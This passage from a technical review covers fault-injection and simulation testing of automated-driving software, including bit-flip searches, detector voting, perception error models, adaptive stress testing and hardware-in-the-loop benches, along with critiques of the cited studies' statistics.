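| One extreme output, random frame | DriveAV and Apollo | None |
| One extreme output, held for 10 to 100 frames | DriveAV and Apollo | A few |
| One extreme output, frame and type selected | Apollo, city | 460 in 561 drives |

These two campaigns do not show that guidance makes a bit flip more dangerous, because they injected different kinds of fault. A random bit flip must pass through the processor and the software before it can change a command, and the change may be tiny, whereas a selected fault starts as an extreme value at a module's output. The flips and the selected faults also ran on different driving systems, because a software conflict prevented the processor injections on Apollo.

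Injecting single extreme outputs in random frames is a much fairer baseline, since it uses the same 41 fault types. It also caused no hazards, so selecting the frames and types clearly helped. How much it helped is harder to judge. The 460 hazards came from 295,200 candidates for the three scenarios, or about 1 in 640. If the Bayesian network found nearly all the critical faults, a few hundred random drives could easily produce no hazards.

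None of these campaigns shows how often a flipped bit produces a maximum throttle command at the wrong moment. To estimate this, testers would have to flip bits in the processor during the 68 critical frames, a next step that Jha and colleagues suggest. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test bench with the necessary tools. The bench flips bits in the registers of real processors and lets the errors spread through the driving software in a closed loop.

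### Choosing the bit and the moment

DriveFI injects brief faults, on the assumption that error correction protects the memory. Zhao and colleagues studied flipped bits in a network's stored weights, where the errors persist from frame to frame. Their tool, STAFI, chooses which bits to flip and when to switch to the damaged network. They tested it in the CARLA simulator on Supercombo, the OpenPilot network that estimates the car's path and the position of the lead vehicle.

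STAFI first ranks the weights by the score (g × w)² described in the previous section and keeps the top 100. It then flips one bit at a time and measures how the path predicted by the network changes on recorded drives:

S = predicted value after the flip − predicted value before

The value is the predicted position along the road for unintended acceleration and across the road for steering. STAFI keeps the flip with the highest score and repeats the search for a second bit with the first still flipped. It tries only the sign, exponent and top seven fraction bits, which gives 1,600 candidates per round. Two rounds take about 3,200 trials, compared with about 1.3 million for testing all pairs. This search can miss pairs of flips that are dangerous only together.

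The timing rules come from STPA, as in the work of Rubaiyat and colleagues:

| Situation | Fault that STAFI activates |
|---|---|
| Short time gap to the vehicle ahead, and closing in | Acceleration |
| Close to the left lane boundary, above a set speed | Steering left |
| Close to the right lane boundary, above a set speed | Steering right |

In the simulations, the car starts 50 metres behind another vehicle at 35 mph, a gap of 3.2 seconds. Zhao and colleagues give 2.5 seconds as an example threshold, with which the acceleration fault would start once the gap falls below about 39 metres. For each method, they ran five types of fault (acceleration, steering left, steering right, and acceleration combined with steering in either direction) 20 times in each of four scenarios, for a total of 400 drives.

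| Choice of bits | Timing | Forward-collision hazard | Lane-departure hazard | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Rules | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| From top 20 weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| From top 20 weights | Rules | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| STAFI's bit search | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
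| STAFI's bit search | Rules | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of bits made far more difference than the timing. With STAFI's bits, the timing rules raised both hazard rates and cut the average time to a hazard from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds. The collision rates rose by 2 or 3 percentage points, about what chance could produce between two sets of 400 drives. With bits from the 20 highest-ranked weights, the rules cut the number of drives with forward hazards from 12 to 6, and in the other comparisons they changed nothing. Zhao and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that rule-based timing consistently increased hazards across all methods. The random injection times were also restricted to between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, when the car was fast and already close to the vehicle ahead.

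Steering faults were the most harmful. Flips chosen to steer right caused a lane departure in every drive, after 1.3 seconds on average. Rubaiyat and colleagues cite 1.8 seconds as a driver's average reaction time to a visual warning, so a supervising driver would often react too late even if the system warned them immediately.

### Sign bits against exponent bits

Zhao and colleagues report that STAFI finds 29.56 times as many critical faults as the strongest baseline, which uses the top 20 weights with random timing. The figure matches the sum of STAFI's two hazard rates, 118.25%, divided by the same sum for the baseline, 4%. That 4% is 16 hazards in 400 drives, and the baseline's 1% rate of lane departures is the same as in the fault-free drives. Small changes in these counts would therefore change the ratio greatly.

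A more serious problem is that all the baselines flip only sign bits, while STAFI may also flip exponent bits, which can change a weight far more. Most of the bits it chose were in the exponent or the sign, so part of its advantage may come from having access to the exponent. A fair baseline would flip random exponent bits in the same 100 weights. Without it, the experiment shows that STAFI finds dangerous flips, but not how much the search contributes.

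It is also unclear how often such faults would get past error correction. Zhao and colleagues chose double bit flips, which the common type of error-correcting memory cannot repair when both are in the same protected block. But as they describe the search, the two bits can belong to different weights. If those weights are in different blocks, the memory would repair both flips.

The main experiments use OpenPilot 0.8.9, an old version. A smaller test used version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network with 16-bit weights. In 40 drives across two scenarios, with only acceleration faults, STAFI's flips caused forward-collision hazards in 35% of drives and forward collisions in 27.5%. This suggests that the weakness persists in the newer design. The test included no random timing, so it does not show whether the timing rules still matter.

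### Larger planning models

Supercombo is a single network that turns camera images into a planned path, so STAFI already tests a largely end-to-end system. Closed-loop studies of bit flips appear to be lacking for vision-language driving models, which combine image recognition with a language model. *CREATE* (2026) studies a related problem in embodied AI systems, such as robots, that have a learned planner and a learned controller. Its experiments use 8-bit inputs and flip bits in the results of matrix multiplications and convolutions while the networks run.

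In these experiments, errors strongly distorted the output of the planner's normalisation layers and affected the controller's less. A normalisation layer rescales a set of values by their common spread, so one extreme value changes all the others. If 1,000 values have a typical size of 1 and a bit flip turns one of them into 1,000, the spread grows about 32 times, and the layer shrinks the other 999 values by that factor. Language models contain many such layers, so a driving model built on a language model could have the same weakness, but a robot's task performance is weak evidence of how soon a car would leave its lane.

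### Testing a vote among three detectors

Injection can also test a safety mechanism, which is its main purpose in ISO 26262. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, tested whether several object detectors can outvote a damaged one. They used the small, medium and large versions of YOLOv5, a common detector, and made damaged copies by changing weights in a random layer to values between −100 and 300. The damage lasted the whole drive, in which the car followed another vehicle along a short single-lane route in CARLA.

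With three detectors, the voter accepts an object if two of them report the same class and boxes that overlap by more than 0.8. The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. With two detectors, both must agree. If there is no agreement, the voter outputs nothing and the car keeps its current speed and course.

| Detectors | Damaged | Drives with a collision, out of 10 |
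|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 or 7, depending on the combination |
| 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 or 7, depending on the combination |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |

Three detectors coped with one damaged copy in all 20 drives, ten for each of two combinations. A pair with one damaged copy did badly, and its first collision came at about frame 65, earlier than the frame 89 to 119 seen with a single damaged detector. The likely reason is that the car started close behind the other vehicle and, when the detectors disagreed, drove on because no detection was accepted. Braking whenever the detectors disagreed would probably have prevented many of these collisions, but it would also have caused needless stops.

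The damage in this test was also easy to outvote. A weight of 300 is extreme, and one of the damaged detectors covered the image with false boxes that other detectors are unlikely to report. Voting would not catch a subtler mistake that all three detectors share, such as the one over the umbrella.

The overlap rule could wrongly reject small objects. If two boxes of equal size are 10 pixels wide and one is shifted 2 pixels sideways, their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67, and the voter rejects a pedestrian whom both detectors found. The test route had no distant pedestrians. Wen and colleagues assume that the voter never fails, and they did not measure the computing time that three detectors need.

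### How long a fault may last

A safety mechanism also has to act in time. The fault-tolerant time interval is the time a fault can be present before a hazardous event occurs, so detecting the fault and reacting to it must together take less than this. Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues, in *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, measured it in simulation. They made faults last longer and longer until the car strayed too far from its path or the steering reached its limit. In their example, a small car 1.19 metres wide drives in a lane of 2.5 metres, so it may stray by

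(2.5 − 1.19) / 2 = 0.655 metres

The car took a bend at a city junction at up to 45 km/h, using a conventional steering controller that relied on satellite positioning. The car tolerated a permanent failure of the positioning signal for 177 milliseconds, or about 2.2 metres of travel at that speed. Juez Uriagereka and colleagues also give worst cases of 625 milliseconds for the position input and 645 milliseconds for the steering. These are hard to reconcile with the shorter figure, so an engineer would have to design for 177 milliseconds.

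The DriveFI study used 7.5 frames per second, which puts frames 133 milliseconds apart. A monitor that waits for two consecutive wrong frames before reacting could therefore exceed a limit of 177 milliseconds, although waiting would prevent many false alarms.

Switching the function off is not always safe, because a car in the middle of a bend still needs steering. *Early Assessment of System-Level Safety Mechanisms through Co-Simulation-based Fault Injection* (Munaro and Muntean, 2022) distinguishes fail-safe mechanisms, which bring the system to a safe state, from fail-operational ones, which keep the function running. The three-detector vote is fail-operational as long as only one detector is damaged. Testers can use simulated fault injection to compare both kinds before the hardware exists.

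For learned perception and planning, the interval depends heavily on the scene. In the Apollo simulations, the car almost always stayed safe after a single frame of extreme output, and creating a hazard at an arbitrary moment took around 20 frames of full throttle. When δ was only a few metres, one frame could be enough. A time limit measured on an open road would therefore be too long for a car that has just begun to brake for a pedestrian.

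## Closed-loop simulation of planning: perception errors, extreme traffic and overload

A planner can cause a collision even when the computer works perfectly, because its object list is wrong, the traffic does something the planner handles badly, or its data arrive too late. Testers can create all three conditions in a closed-loop simulation. They often leave out simulated camera images and lidar points, so each drive takes much less computation.

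### Perception error models

A simulator holds the true position of every road user. A perception error model turns these positions into the kind of flawed object list that a real perception system might produce, and the planner drives using that list. In the simplest version, the tester chooses the rate and size of the errors by hand. For example, the model might drop each pedestrian from the list in 10% of frames and shift the pedestrian's position by half a metre on average in the rest.

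Real errors tend to come in runs, because a pedestrian behind a parked van stays hidden for many frames. If a detector misses her in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses her in ten given consecutive frames is 1 in 10 billion. If instead a miss follows 90% of misses and 1.1% of detections, the overall miss rate is still 10%, but that chance rises to about 4%. An offline test would give both detectors the same score, although the second is much more likely to make the car brake late.

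Nascimento and colleagues describe models that learn such patterns from the recorded errors of production systems. One type is a hidden Markov model, which represents perception as switching between a few unobserved states, such as a clear and an obstructed view. Fitting it to the recordings gives estimates of how often perception switches and which errors each state produces. Another type trains two neural networks against each other. One generates sequences of errors and the other learns to distinguish them from recorded ones, until the generated sequences look realistic over longer periods. Both types need recordings for which the engineers know the true positions. A learned model describes only the perception software and conditions in those recordings, so a new version of the detector may make it obsolete.

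Some error models go through the true objects one by one and may drop, shift or mislabel each of them. Nascimento and colleagues point out that such a model cannot create a phantom object, because on an empty road it has no object to alter. To add phantoms, it needs a separate process that sets how often, where and for how long they appear.

### Six perception errors at one intersection

Nascimento and colleagues chose the errors in their simulations by hand, including phantoms. The automated car starts 250 metres from an intersection without traffic lights and has to cross a one-way street on which five vehicles with right of way accelerate to 54 km/h. The planner is a programmed rule that predicts when the intersection will be free, picks the nearest gap the car can reach within the speed limit, and adjusts the throttle and brake to arrive in the middle of that gap.

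They ran 18,356 simulated drives, 8,695 without an injected error (the baseline) and 9,661 with one. They tested 20 error settings, each at five probabilities from 1 to 50% and in both an intermittent and a permanent version, with about 50 drives per combination. The perception data contained some random noise in every drive.

The results are odds ratios, where the odds of a collision are the number of drives with a collision divided by the number without. Nascimento and colleagues give the baseline odds as 0.01, and their other statistics imply about 0.013, or some 110 collisions. With a baseline of 0.013, an odds ratio of 5.2 means that about one drive in 16 ended in a collision.

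| Error | What the planner receives | Odds ratio for a collision (95% interval) | Reduction in average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One real vehicle is absent | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | All vehicles in a 40° to 60° sector are absent | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) | 1.72 m |
| Phantom | One vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) | 1.60 m |
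| Latency | Data 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift | Distances to the intersection wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) | 1.52 m |

All the errors except linear drift significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift's only significant effect was to shorten the closest distance to another vehicle. But it was tested at only one setting, and so in about 500 drives, compared with about 4,000 for angular drift. Its odds ratio corresponds to roughly nine collisions, which is too few to conclude that linear drift is harmless.

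The injected errors alone cannot explain the distances in the last column. Across the five probabilities, about 82% of the drives in the permanent version contained no error, because the simulator decides only once per drive whether to inject one. The closest distance in those drives should have averaged 8.62 metres, as in the baseline. Even if the car had hit another vehicle in all the other drives, the overall average would have been 7.05 metres, which is more than the reported 6.89. An error probability of 1% also shortened the distance by 1.62 metres, almost as much as the 1.77 metres at 50%. Something else seems to have differed between the baseline and the drives with the injection module switched on, perhaps the timing of the simulation.

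This difference may also have affected the odds of a collision, so comparing the drives with injection to each other is more reliable than comparing them to the baseline. Among the drives with injection, the odds ratio rose from 0.64 at a probability of 1% to 8.53 at 50%, which is strong evidence that the errors themselves cause collisions.

The study probably understates the danger of a lasting error. Permanent errors had an odds ratio of 3.86 and intermittent ones 2.34, even though most of the drives classed as permanent contained no error. If those error-free drives had collisions at the baseline rate, about one in five of the drives with an actual permanent error ended in a collision. An intermittent error with a probability of 10% almost never lasts for ten processing cycles, or 0.15 seconds. Failing to detect a vehicle hidden behind a van is more like a permanent error.

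### What one intersection can show

The crossing vehicles all came from the left. Rotating their perceived positions to the right by 5°, 10°, 20° and 25° gave odds ratios of 1.28, 4.14, 5.27 and 7.23, the last three of which were significant. No rotation to the left had a significant effect. In a mirror image of the intersection, rotations to the left would presumably be the dangerous ones.

The effect also depended on which vehicle the error involved. Deleting the first vehicle or adding a phantom based on it gave an odds ratio of 6.09. The ratio was 5.00 for the second vehicle and 0.24 for the third, so errors involving the third appeared to make the crossing safer. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to the layout and expect that other starting positions or speeds would change it.

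Tests at a single intersection can therefore show that a planner is sensitive to a type of error and which circumstances make that error dangerous there, but they cannot rank errors in general. As in the DriveFI simulations, no vehicle follows the car, so hard braking for a phantom looks safer than it is. A drive in which the car stops and never finds a gap also counts as collision-free, which makes phantoms look less harmful. Nascimento and colleagues suggest that future studies also count unsuccessful crossings.

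### Adaptive stress testing

Testers can also change the traffic instead of corrupting the object list. They usually use a search algorithm to find traffic that makes the planner fail. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, distinguish a logical scenario, which gives ranges such as a speed between 10 and 20 m/s, from a concrete one, which gives exact values. A search runs one concrete scenario, scores how close it came to a failure, and uses the score to choose the next. DriveFI's safety margin, by contrast, helps testers find dangerous moments in unchanged traffic.

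Some searches stop at the first collision, while others look for the most severe one or for as many different ones as possible. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. The argument for this is that developers cannot eliminate every failure in unpredictable traffic, so they need to know which are most likely. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to an aircraft collision avoidance system.

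Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search treats everything the planner does not control as a move in a game:

1. The tester defines a set of failure states E, such as all collisions, and a probability distribution for each disturbance.
2. A search algorithm, the solver, chooses the disturbances for one time step. For each pedestrian these are an acceleration in two directions and errors in the measured position and speed.
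3. The simulator moves the pedestrians, adds the errors to the measurements and passes them to the planner, which moves the car.
4. The simulator reports whether the car has reached a failure state and how likely the disturbances were.
5. A reward function turns this into a score, from which the solver learns to choose better disturbances.

The solver needs no access to the planner's internal workings. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the objective as

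maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

where s stands for the states of the simulation and a for the disturbances. The solver thus looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure.

In practice, it maximises a reward that only approximates this probability. Koren and colleagues give a reward of 0 for a collision. If a drive ends without one, the reward is −10,000 minus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian, which guides early attempts towards a collision. They give every other step a reward of −log(1 + M), where M measures how far the disturbance lies from normal behaviour. For a single disturbance, M is its size in standard deviations. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses −M instead.

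Suppose a pedestrian's acceleration varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². She could walk into the car's path after accelerating at 2 m/s² for one time step (M = 4) or at 0.5 m/s² for four time steps (M = 1 each). Both change her speed by the same amount.

| Score | One step at 2 m/s² | Four steps at 0.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the probability, relative to no disturbance | −8 | −2 |
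| Reward of Corso and colleagues | −4 | −4 |
| Reward of Koren and colleagues | −1.6 | −2.8 |

Under the normal distribution, the gentle path is about 400 times as likely as the sudden movement. But the two paths score equally under the reward used by Corso and colleagues, and the sudden movement scores higher under the one used by Koren and colleagues. So the failure that a solver returns as "most likely" may not be the most likely one, even under the tester's own assumptions.

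Koren and colleagues compared two solvers, Monte Carlo tree search and deep reinforcement learning. The first builds a tree of possible sequences and explores the promising branches, and the second trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The car drove at 25 mph under a simple programmed rule that ignores pedestrians until they are on the road. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is unsafe.

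| Start | Simulation steps, tree search | Simulation steps, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, near the car's lane | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, 2 metres further back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million |

Tree search and reinforcement learning both found collisions in all three cases, and those found by reinforcement learning were more likely. Koren and colleagues say reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did, but in the second case it needed 43%. They also multiplied the average steps in a single run of tree search by 100, to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. In the second case, an average single run took only 18,500 steps, far fewer than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore has a clear advantage in steps only when collisions are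 hard to find.

### Crashes that the car could not avoid

Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian in two of the three cases, and they accept that such collisions do not help a designer improve the car. Only the second case exposed a flaw in the planner, which detected the pedestrian too late because she was still on the pavement. The solver treated all three collisions alike because they all belonged to the failure set E.

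Corso and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with two cars and two pedestrians. The original method returned 25 failures, the maximum they had asked for. In all of them, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. They tried two remedies.

One remedy is to count a collision as a failure only if the car behaved improperly. Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines a minimum safe distance and how a vehicle must respond once the distance falls below it. A car that travels at 11.1 m/s, reacts instantly and brakes at 0.7 g needs a safe distance of 9 metres from a stationary pedestrian ahead. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead and the car brakes at the required rate, a collision is not the car's fault under these rules. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. With the new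 reward, the car had behaved improperly in all of them, usually for more than a quarter of the drive. In one example, measurement errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked in front of it.

Corso and colleagues assumed a response time of zero because their simulated car reacted instantly. With a response time of half a second, the safe distance would be about 15 metres, so the result depends on the tester choosing realistic values.

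The other remedy gives the solver a larger reward for failures that lie far from those it has already found. To measure the distance between two failures, the program divides their paths into equal numbers of segments and averages the distance between the centres of matching segments. Of 25 failures found with this reward, 4 involved the car braking too little for a pedestrian and 6 involved the second car following the first too closely. The other 15 still involved pedestrians approaching the car. Corso and colleagues did not combine the two remedies.

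Zhong and colleagues argue that a car safer than a human driver should also avoid preventable accidents that others cause, but a rule limiting the search to crashes the car is responsible for would exclude these. Lee's differential version of adaptive stress testing, which looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, may identify them without assigning blame. If a second planner avoids a crash under the same disturbances, the first planner's crash was avoidable.

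### Learned planners in avoidable traffic

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, check whether the car could avoid a collision in each scenario they generate. They start from ordinary traffic based on nuScenes or CommonRoad, two collections of driving scenes. A program changes the motion of one other road user just enough to endanger the car, assuming the car does not react. It then keeps that motion fixed and plans a response that the car can begin no sooner than 0.6 seconds after the threat appears. A scenario passes the check if either this response or braking in the lane at up to 8 m/s² prevents a collision.

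The order of these steps matters. When the program planned both motions together, the other vehicle followed the car's evasive manoeuvre. In scenarios where a vehicle cuts in ahead, that vehicle then hit the unreacting car in 41% of attempts, compared with 0 to 1% when the steps were in the proper order. The specification required only an unsafe gap.

Zeng and colleagues tested two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, on 100 avoidable scenarios from each collection, without simulated sensors. A drive failed if the planner caused a collision or left the drivable area. Both planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often than in the original traffic, and almost all the additional failures were collisions with the road user whose motion the program had changed.

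The braking scenarios from nuScenes were mild, typically requiring the car to brake at only 0.5 m/s². Zeng and colleagues therefore made a harder version in which the vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill. By the time the car is allowed to react, it must brake at more than 4 m/s² to stop behind that vehicle.

| Scenario | Cases | Flow Planner, mild → hard | Diffusion Planner, mild → hard |
|---|---|---|---|
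| Vehicle ahead brakes (nuScenes) | 64 | 13% → 42% | 8% → 11% |
| Vehicle ahead brakes (CommonRoad) | 82 | 14% → 57% | 9% → 28% |
| Vehicle cuts in (nuScenes) | 62 | 9% → 58% | 2% → 15% |

The planners differ greatly, and impossible demands do not explain the failures. In the first row, the hard scenarios typically required braking at 2 m/s² and never more than 4 m/s². These values are lower than the 4 m/s² in the specification because the braking only has to prevent contact within the simulated 5 seconds. A car that brakes this gently might still be closing in when the simulation ends, so the real demand may be somewhat higher.

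Traffic can be implausible even when a collision with it is avoidable. Zeng and colleagues compared the accelerations of the altered vehicles in nuScenes with those of recorded vehicles. The two distributions differed by 0.89 m/s² on average, compared with 0.47 m/s² for the traffic before the change and 0.15 m/s² between two random halves of the recordings. The altered vehicles therefore brake and accelerate less like real drivers than they did before the change. Adaptive stress testing addresses plausibility by favouring likely disturbances, but its probabilities depend on the tester's model of behaviour. For example, Koren and colleagues model pedestrians who on average hold their course whether or not a car is coming, whereas many real pedestrians would stop.

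A failure rate of 42% in such a set is useful for comparing planners or checking whether a new version has improved. It does not predict how often the planner would crash on the road, because the search selected for dangerous traffic.

### Tracing failures in a programmed planner

When a search finds a failure in a programmed planner, engineers can often trace it to a line of code. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Apollo 7.0. Its planner sorts each situation into one of 14 types, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign, and runs a fixed sequence of steps for each. They used the code to identify the possible changes between these types, and combined 30 of them with different manoeuvres by one other vehicle. A genetic algorithm then varied that vehicle's position, manoeuvre and starting speed, and kept the best-scoring scenarios.

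In 20,635 test cases, the program detected 520 hazardous behaviours, which Kim and colleagues traced to 15 causes. At most 113 of these could have been collisions. In the rest, the car stood still for too long or failed to complete its task, which includes emergency stops. A search that counts only collisions would have missed most of these behaviours.

In one case, the car had to change lanes but never began to. Apollo allows a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes are no more than 3.8 metres apart, and here they were 3.88 metres apart. In another case, the car stopped at a stop sign, and a change of route made the planner lose the reason for the stop. The car then waited permanently at a virtual wall that the planner had placed there. Kim and colleagues changed the software to address four of the 15 causes, and those problems disappeared without apparent side effects.

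Developers can retrain a learned planner on the scenarios it failed, though it has no set limit, such as 3.8 metres, for an engineer to correct. Zeng and colleagues found that retraining lowered one planner's failure rate in critical traffic. How much it improved depended on the time gap to the vehicle ahead in the training examples, so developers also have to choose carefully which behaviour the examples present as correct.

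One of Apollo's collisions involved both perception and planning. The car did not reliably detect a stopped vehicle until about 20 metres away from it. Braking at the permitted 6 m/s² would have stopped the car in about 6.5 metres, but the planner smoothed the braking for comfort, and the car hit the vehicle. A test that gave the planner a perfect object list might never have revealed this failure, because the car would have begun to brake much earlier.

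### Late data and overload

Late data also shorten the distance left for braking. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car travels 4 metres during 200 milliseconds of added latency. If an obstacle is 40 metres ahead, braking at 5 m/s² is just enough to stop in time. If the car starts to brake 4 metres late, it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 5 × 4) = 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h.

Nascimento and colleagues tested the effect of delaying the object list at their intersection. A delay of 0.29 seconds gave an odds ratio for collision of 0.65 (95% interval 0.20 to 1.55), which is not significant, while a delay of 0.58 seconds gave 3.00 (1.75 to 4.85). A crossing vehicle at top speed travels 8.7 metres in 0.58 seconds, about the average distance at which the car passed the nearest vehicle in the baseline (8.6 metres). This may be why only the longer delay made collisions more frequent. The result for the shorter delay rests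 on only about four collisions, so it does not show that 0.29 seconds is safe.

A planner can correct for much of the delay by using the time stamp on its data. If a detected vehicle continues at 15 m/s, moving its reported position forward 8.7 metres gives the right position. If the vehicle began to brake at 6 m/s² at the start of the 0.58-second delay, the corrected position is wrong by about 1 metre and the speed by 3.5 m/s. Because the correction depends on the time stamp, testers should check separately what happens when the time stamp is wrong.

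The experiment imposes a delay but does not overload a computer. Nascimento and colleagues name overloaded graphics processors, memory bottlenecks and sudden peaks in load as possible causes of latency, and crowded scenes can produce such peaks. If the prediction software considers every pair of road users, 10 pedestrians form 45 pairs and 80 form 3,160. The delay may therefore be longest when the crossing is most crowded, and a test with a fixed delay in light traffic does not cover this combination.

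Overload can also make the delay grow. Suppose a camera delivers an image every 50 milliseconds and the software needs 60 milliseconds to process each one. If it processes every image in order, it falls 10 milliseconds further behind with each image. After 20 images, or one second, the data are 200 milliseconds older than usual, and after three seconds they are 600 milliseconds older. Software that skips images avoids this backlog but updates the object list less often.

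Testers can reproduce both patterns by making the delay depend on the number of road users in the simulated scene. They also have to keep the simulated world moving while the planner computes. Some simulators pause until the planner responds, so even a very slow planner appears to react on time. Testers have to measure the actual delays on the car's own computer.

Added latency also changes which crashes are avoidable. Zeng and colleagues allow the car 0.6 seconds before it responds. If overload adds another 0.6 seconds, a car at 20 m/s travels 12 metres further before it brakes, and a crash that their check found avoidable may no longer be. Testers who add a delay therefore need to repeat the check with the longer response time. If a good planner could avoid the crash without the delay but no planner could with it, the remedy is a faster computer or a lower speed in crowded places.

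## Tests on real hardware: timing, computing faults and interference

In the simulations described so far, the tester decided how late the data arrived and where an error began. On real hardware, delays depend on what else the processor is doing, and a disturbance outside the vehicle may or may not cause an error inside it. Hardware-in-the-loop benches test the onboard computer, and interference tests cover the sensors and their cables.

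### What a real computer adds

*Fault Injection Testing MIL*, a guide from the automotive standards association ASAM, describes tests in which the vehicle function and its surroundings are both models on an ordinary computer. A tester can inject hundreds of faults per minute this way and repeat each one exactly.

In the guide's example, an adaptive cruise control is following a car 40 metres ahead when its distance sensor fails. The engineer expects a failed sensor to output either 0 or "not a number", feeds the model each value in turn, and checks that the car does not brake hard. This test misses failures that the engineer did not expect. A sensor with a loose connector, for example, might repeat its last value, or send nothing and leave the software waiting. On a hardware bench, the tester can unplug the sensor and see what happens.

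Programs on a real computer also share processor time, so a detector that usually takes 60 milliseconds may take 90 when the planner needs the same processor. The fixed delays in the previous section leave out this variation.

### The ADDT bench

*ADDT* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a bench of this kind. A workstation runs the CARLA simulator and sends camera images over Ethernet to an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The Jetson runs the driving software and returns steering, throttle and brake commands for the simulated car. It receives ten images per second from each camera and sends 100 commands per second.

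The bench simulates lost camera frames by delaying their time stamps. An image counts as lost if it arrives too late for the perception software to use. The table shows the share of drives in which a modular driving system completed its task. The rows marked "generated" come from tests that a language model wrote in *FaultGene*, a later project by Yuan and Kurdahi, who also worked on the bench.

| Task | Tests | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
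|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | Bench | 99.58% | 99.58% | 97.92% | 94.16% |
| Following a vehicle | Generated | 97.92% | 96.05% | 95.91% | 92.37% |
| Sharp bend | Bench | 100.00% | 99.58% | 96.25% | 88.75% |
| Sharp bend | Generated | 99.58% | 98.60% | 94.83% | 86.18% |
| Overtaking | Bench | 97.08% | 87.50% | 73.75% | 54.58% |
| Overtaking | Generated | 94.83% | 85.25% | 71.69% | 62.33% |

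Losing frames affected overtaking far more than the other tasks. One lost frame doubles the interval between images from 100 to 200 milliseconds. The gap to the vehicle ahead hardly changes in that time if the car is following at the same speed, but it shrinks by 2 metres if the car is closing in at 10 m/s to overtake. A test of following alone would have suggested that the system copes well with losing a tenth of its images.

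All twelve bench results are multiples of 1/240, so each probably comes from 240 drives. If so, the three tasks differ by at most seven drives at 1% loss, which is too few to rank them. The success rate also does not separate collisions from manoeuvres the car merely failed to complete.

Yuan and Kurdahi also report results for PilotNet, an end-to-end network that turns front-camera images into steering commands. As frame loss rose from 1% to 10%, its success rate on the bench fell from 100% to 90.33% in lane following and from 98.39% to 84.60% on sharp bends. PilotNet's developers designed it for lane keeping, so the tests did not include overtaking, the task in which the modular system did worst.

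### Processor faults on the bench

The tester studies computing faults by using LLFI and NVBitFI to inject one, three or five bit flips into the perception, planning or control program. Yuan and Kurdahi report that control faults did the most harm, planning faults less, and perception faults the least. The pattern was clearest on sharp bends and during overtaking.

This order fits what the DriveFI simulations showed about masking. Planning and control can still filter out a wrong object position, but a wrong steering command goes straight to the wheels. The type of controller may also contribute, since the modular system in *FaultGene* uses a PID controller. It adds up past deviations from the planned path, so an error in that sum can affect many later commands.

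The ranking is per injected flip, so it does not show which component would cause the most failures on the road. A PID controller is a few lines of arithmetic, while a camera network keeps the graphics processor busy much of the time, so a stray particle is far more likely to hit the network's computation. If a control flip were ten times as likely to spoil a drive but perception received a hundred times as many flips, perception would still cause ten times as many failures.

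### How FaultGene writes its tests

Each combination of traffic, fault, timing and severity needs its own scenario. Yuan and Kurdahi use a language model, Qwen3-14B, to write them. The model is given an ordinary scenario in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes, and a specification of the fault's type, trigger condition and severity. It must write a new Scenic program that adds the fault but keeps the road, the vehicles and the intended manoeuvre.

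Untrained, the model often gets this wrong, so Yuan and Kurdahi first had it correct its own attempts:

1. The model writes a program, and the bench runs it.
2. A second model watches the video and gives each of several features, such as a vehicle cutting in, a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. The procedure compares these scores with those from a test that engineers built by hand. It rejects the program if any feature differs by more than a set threshold.
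4. It also checks whether the fault visibly affected the drive, for example through a near collision or an interrupted manoeuvre. A traffic deadlock does not count.
5. If the program fails either check or does not run, the model receives a description of the problem and tries again.

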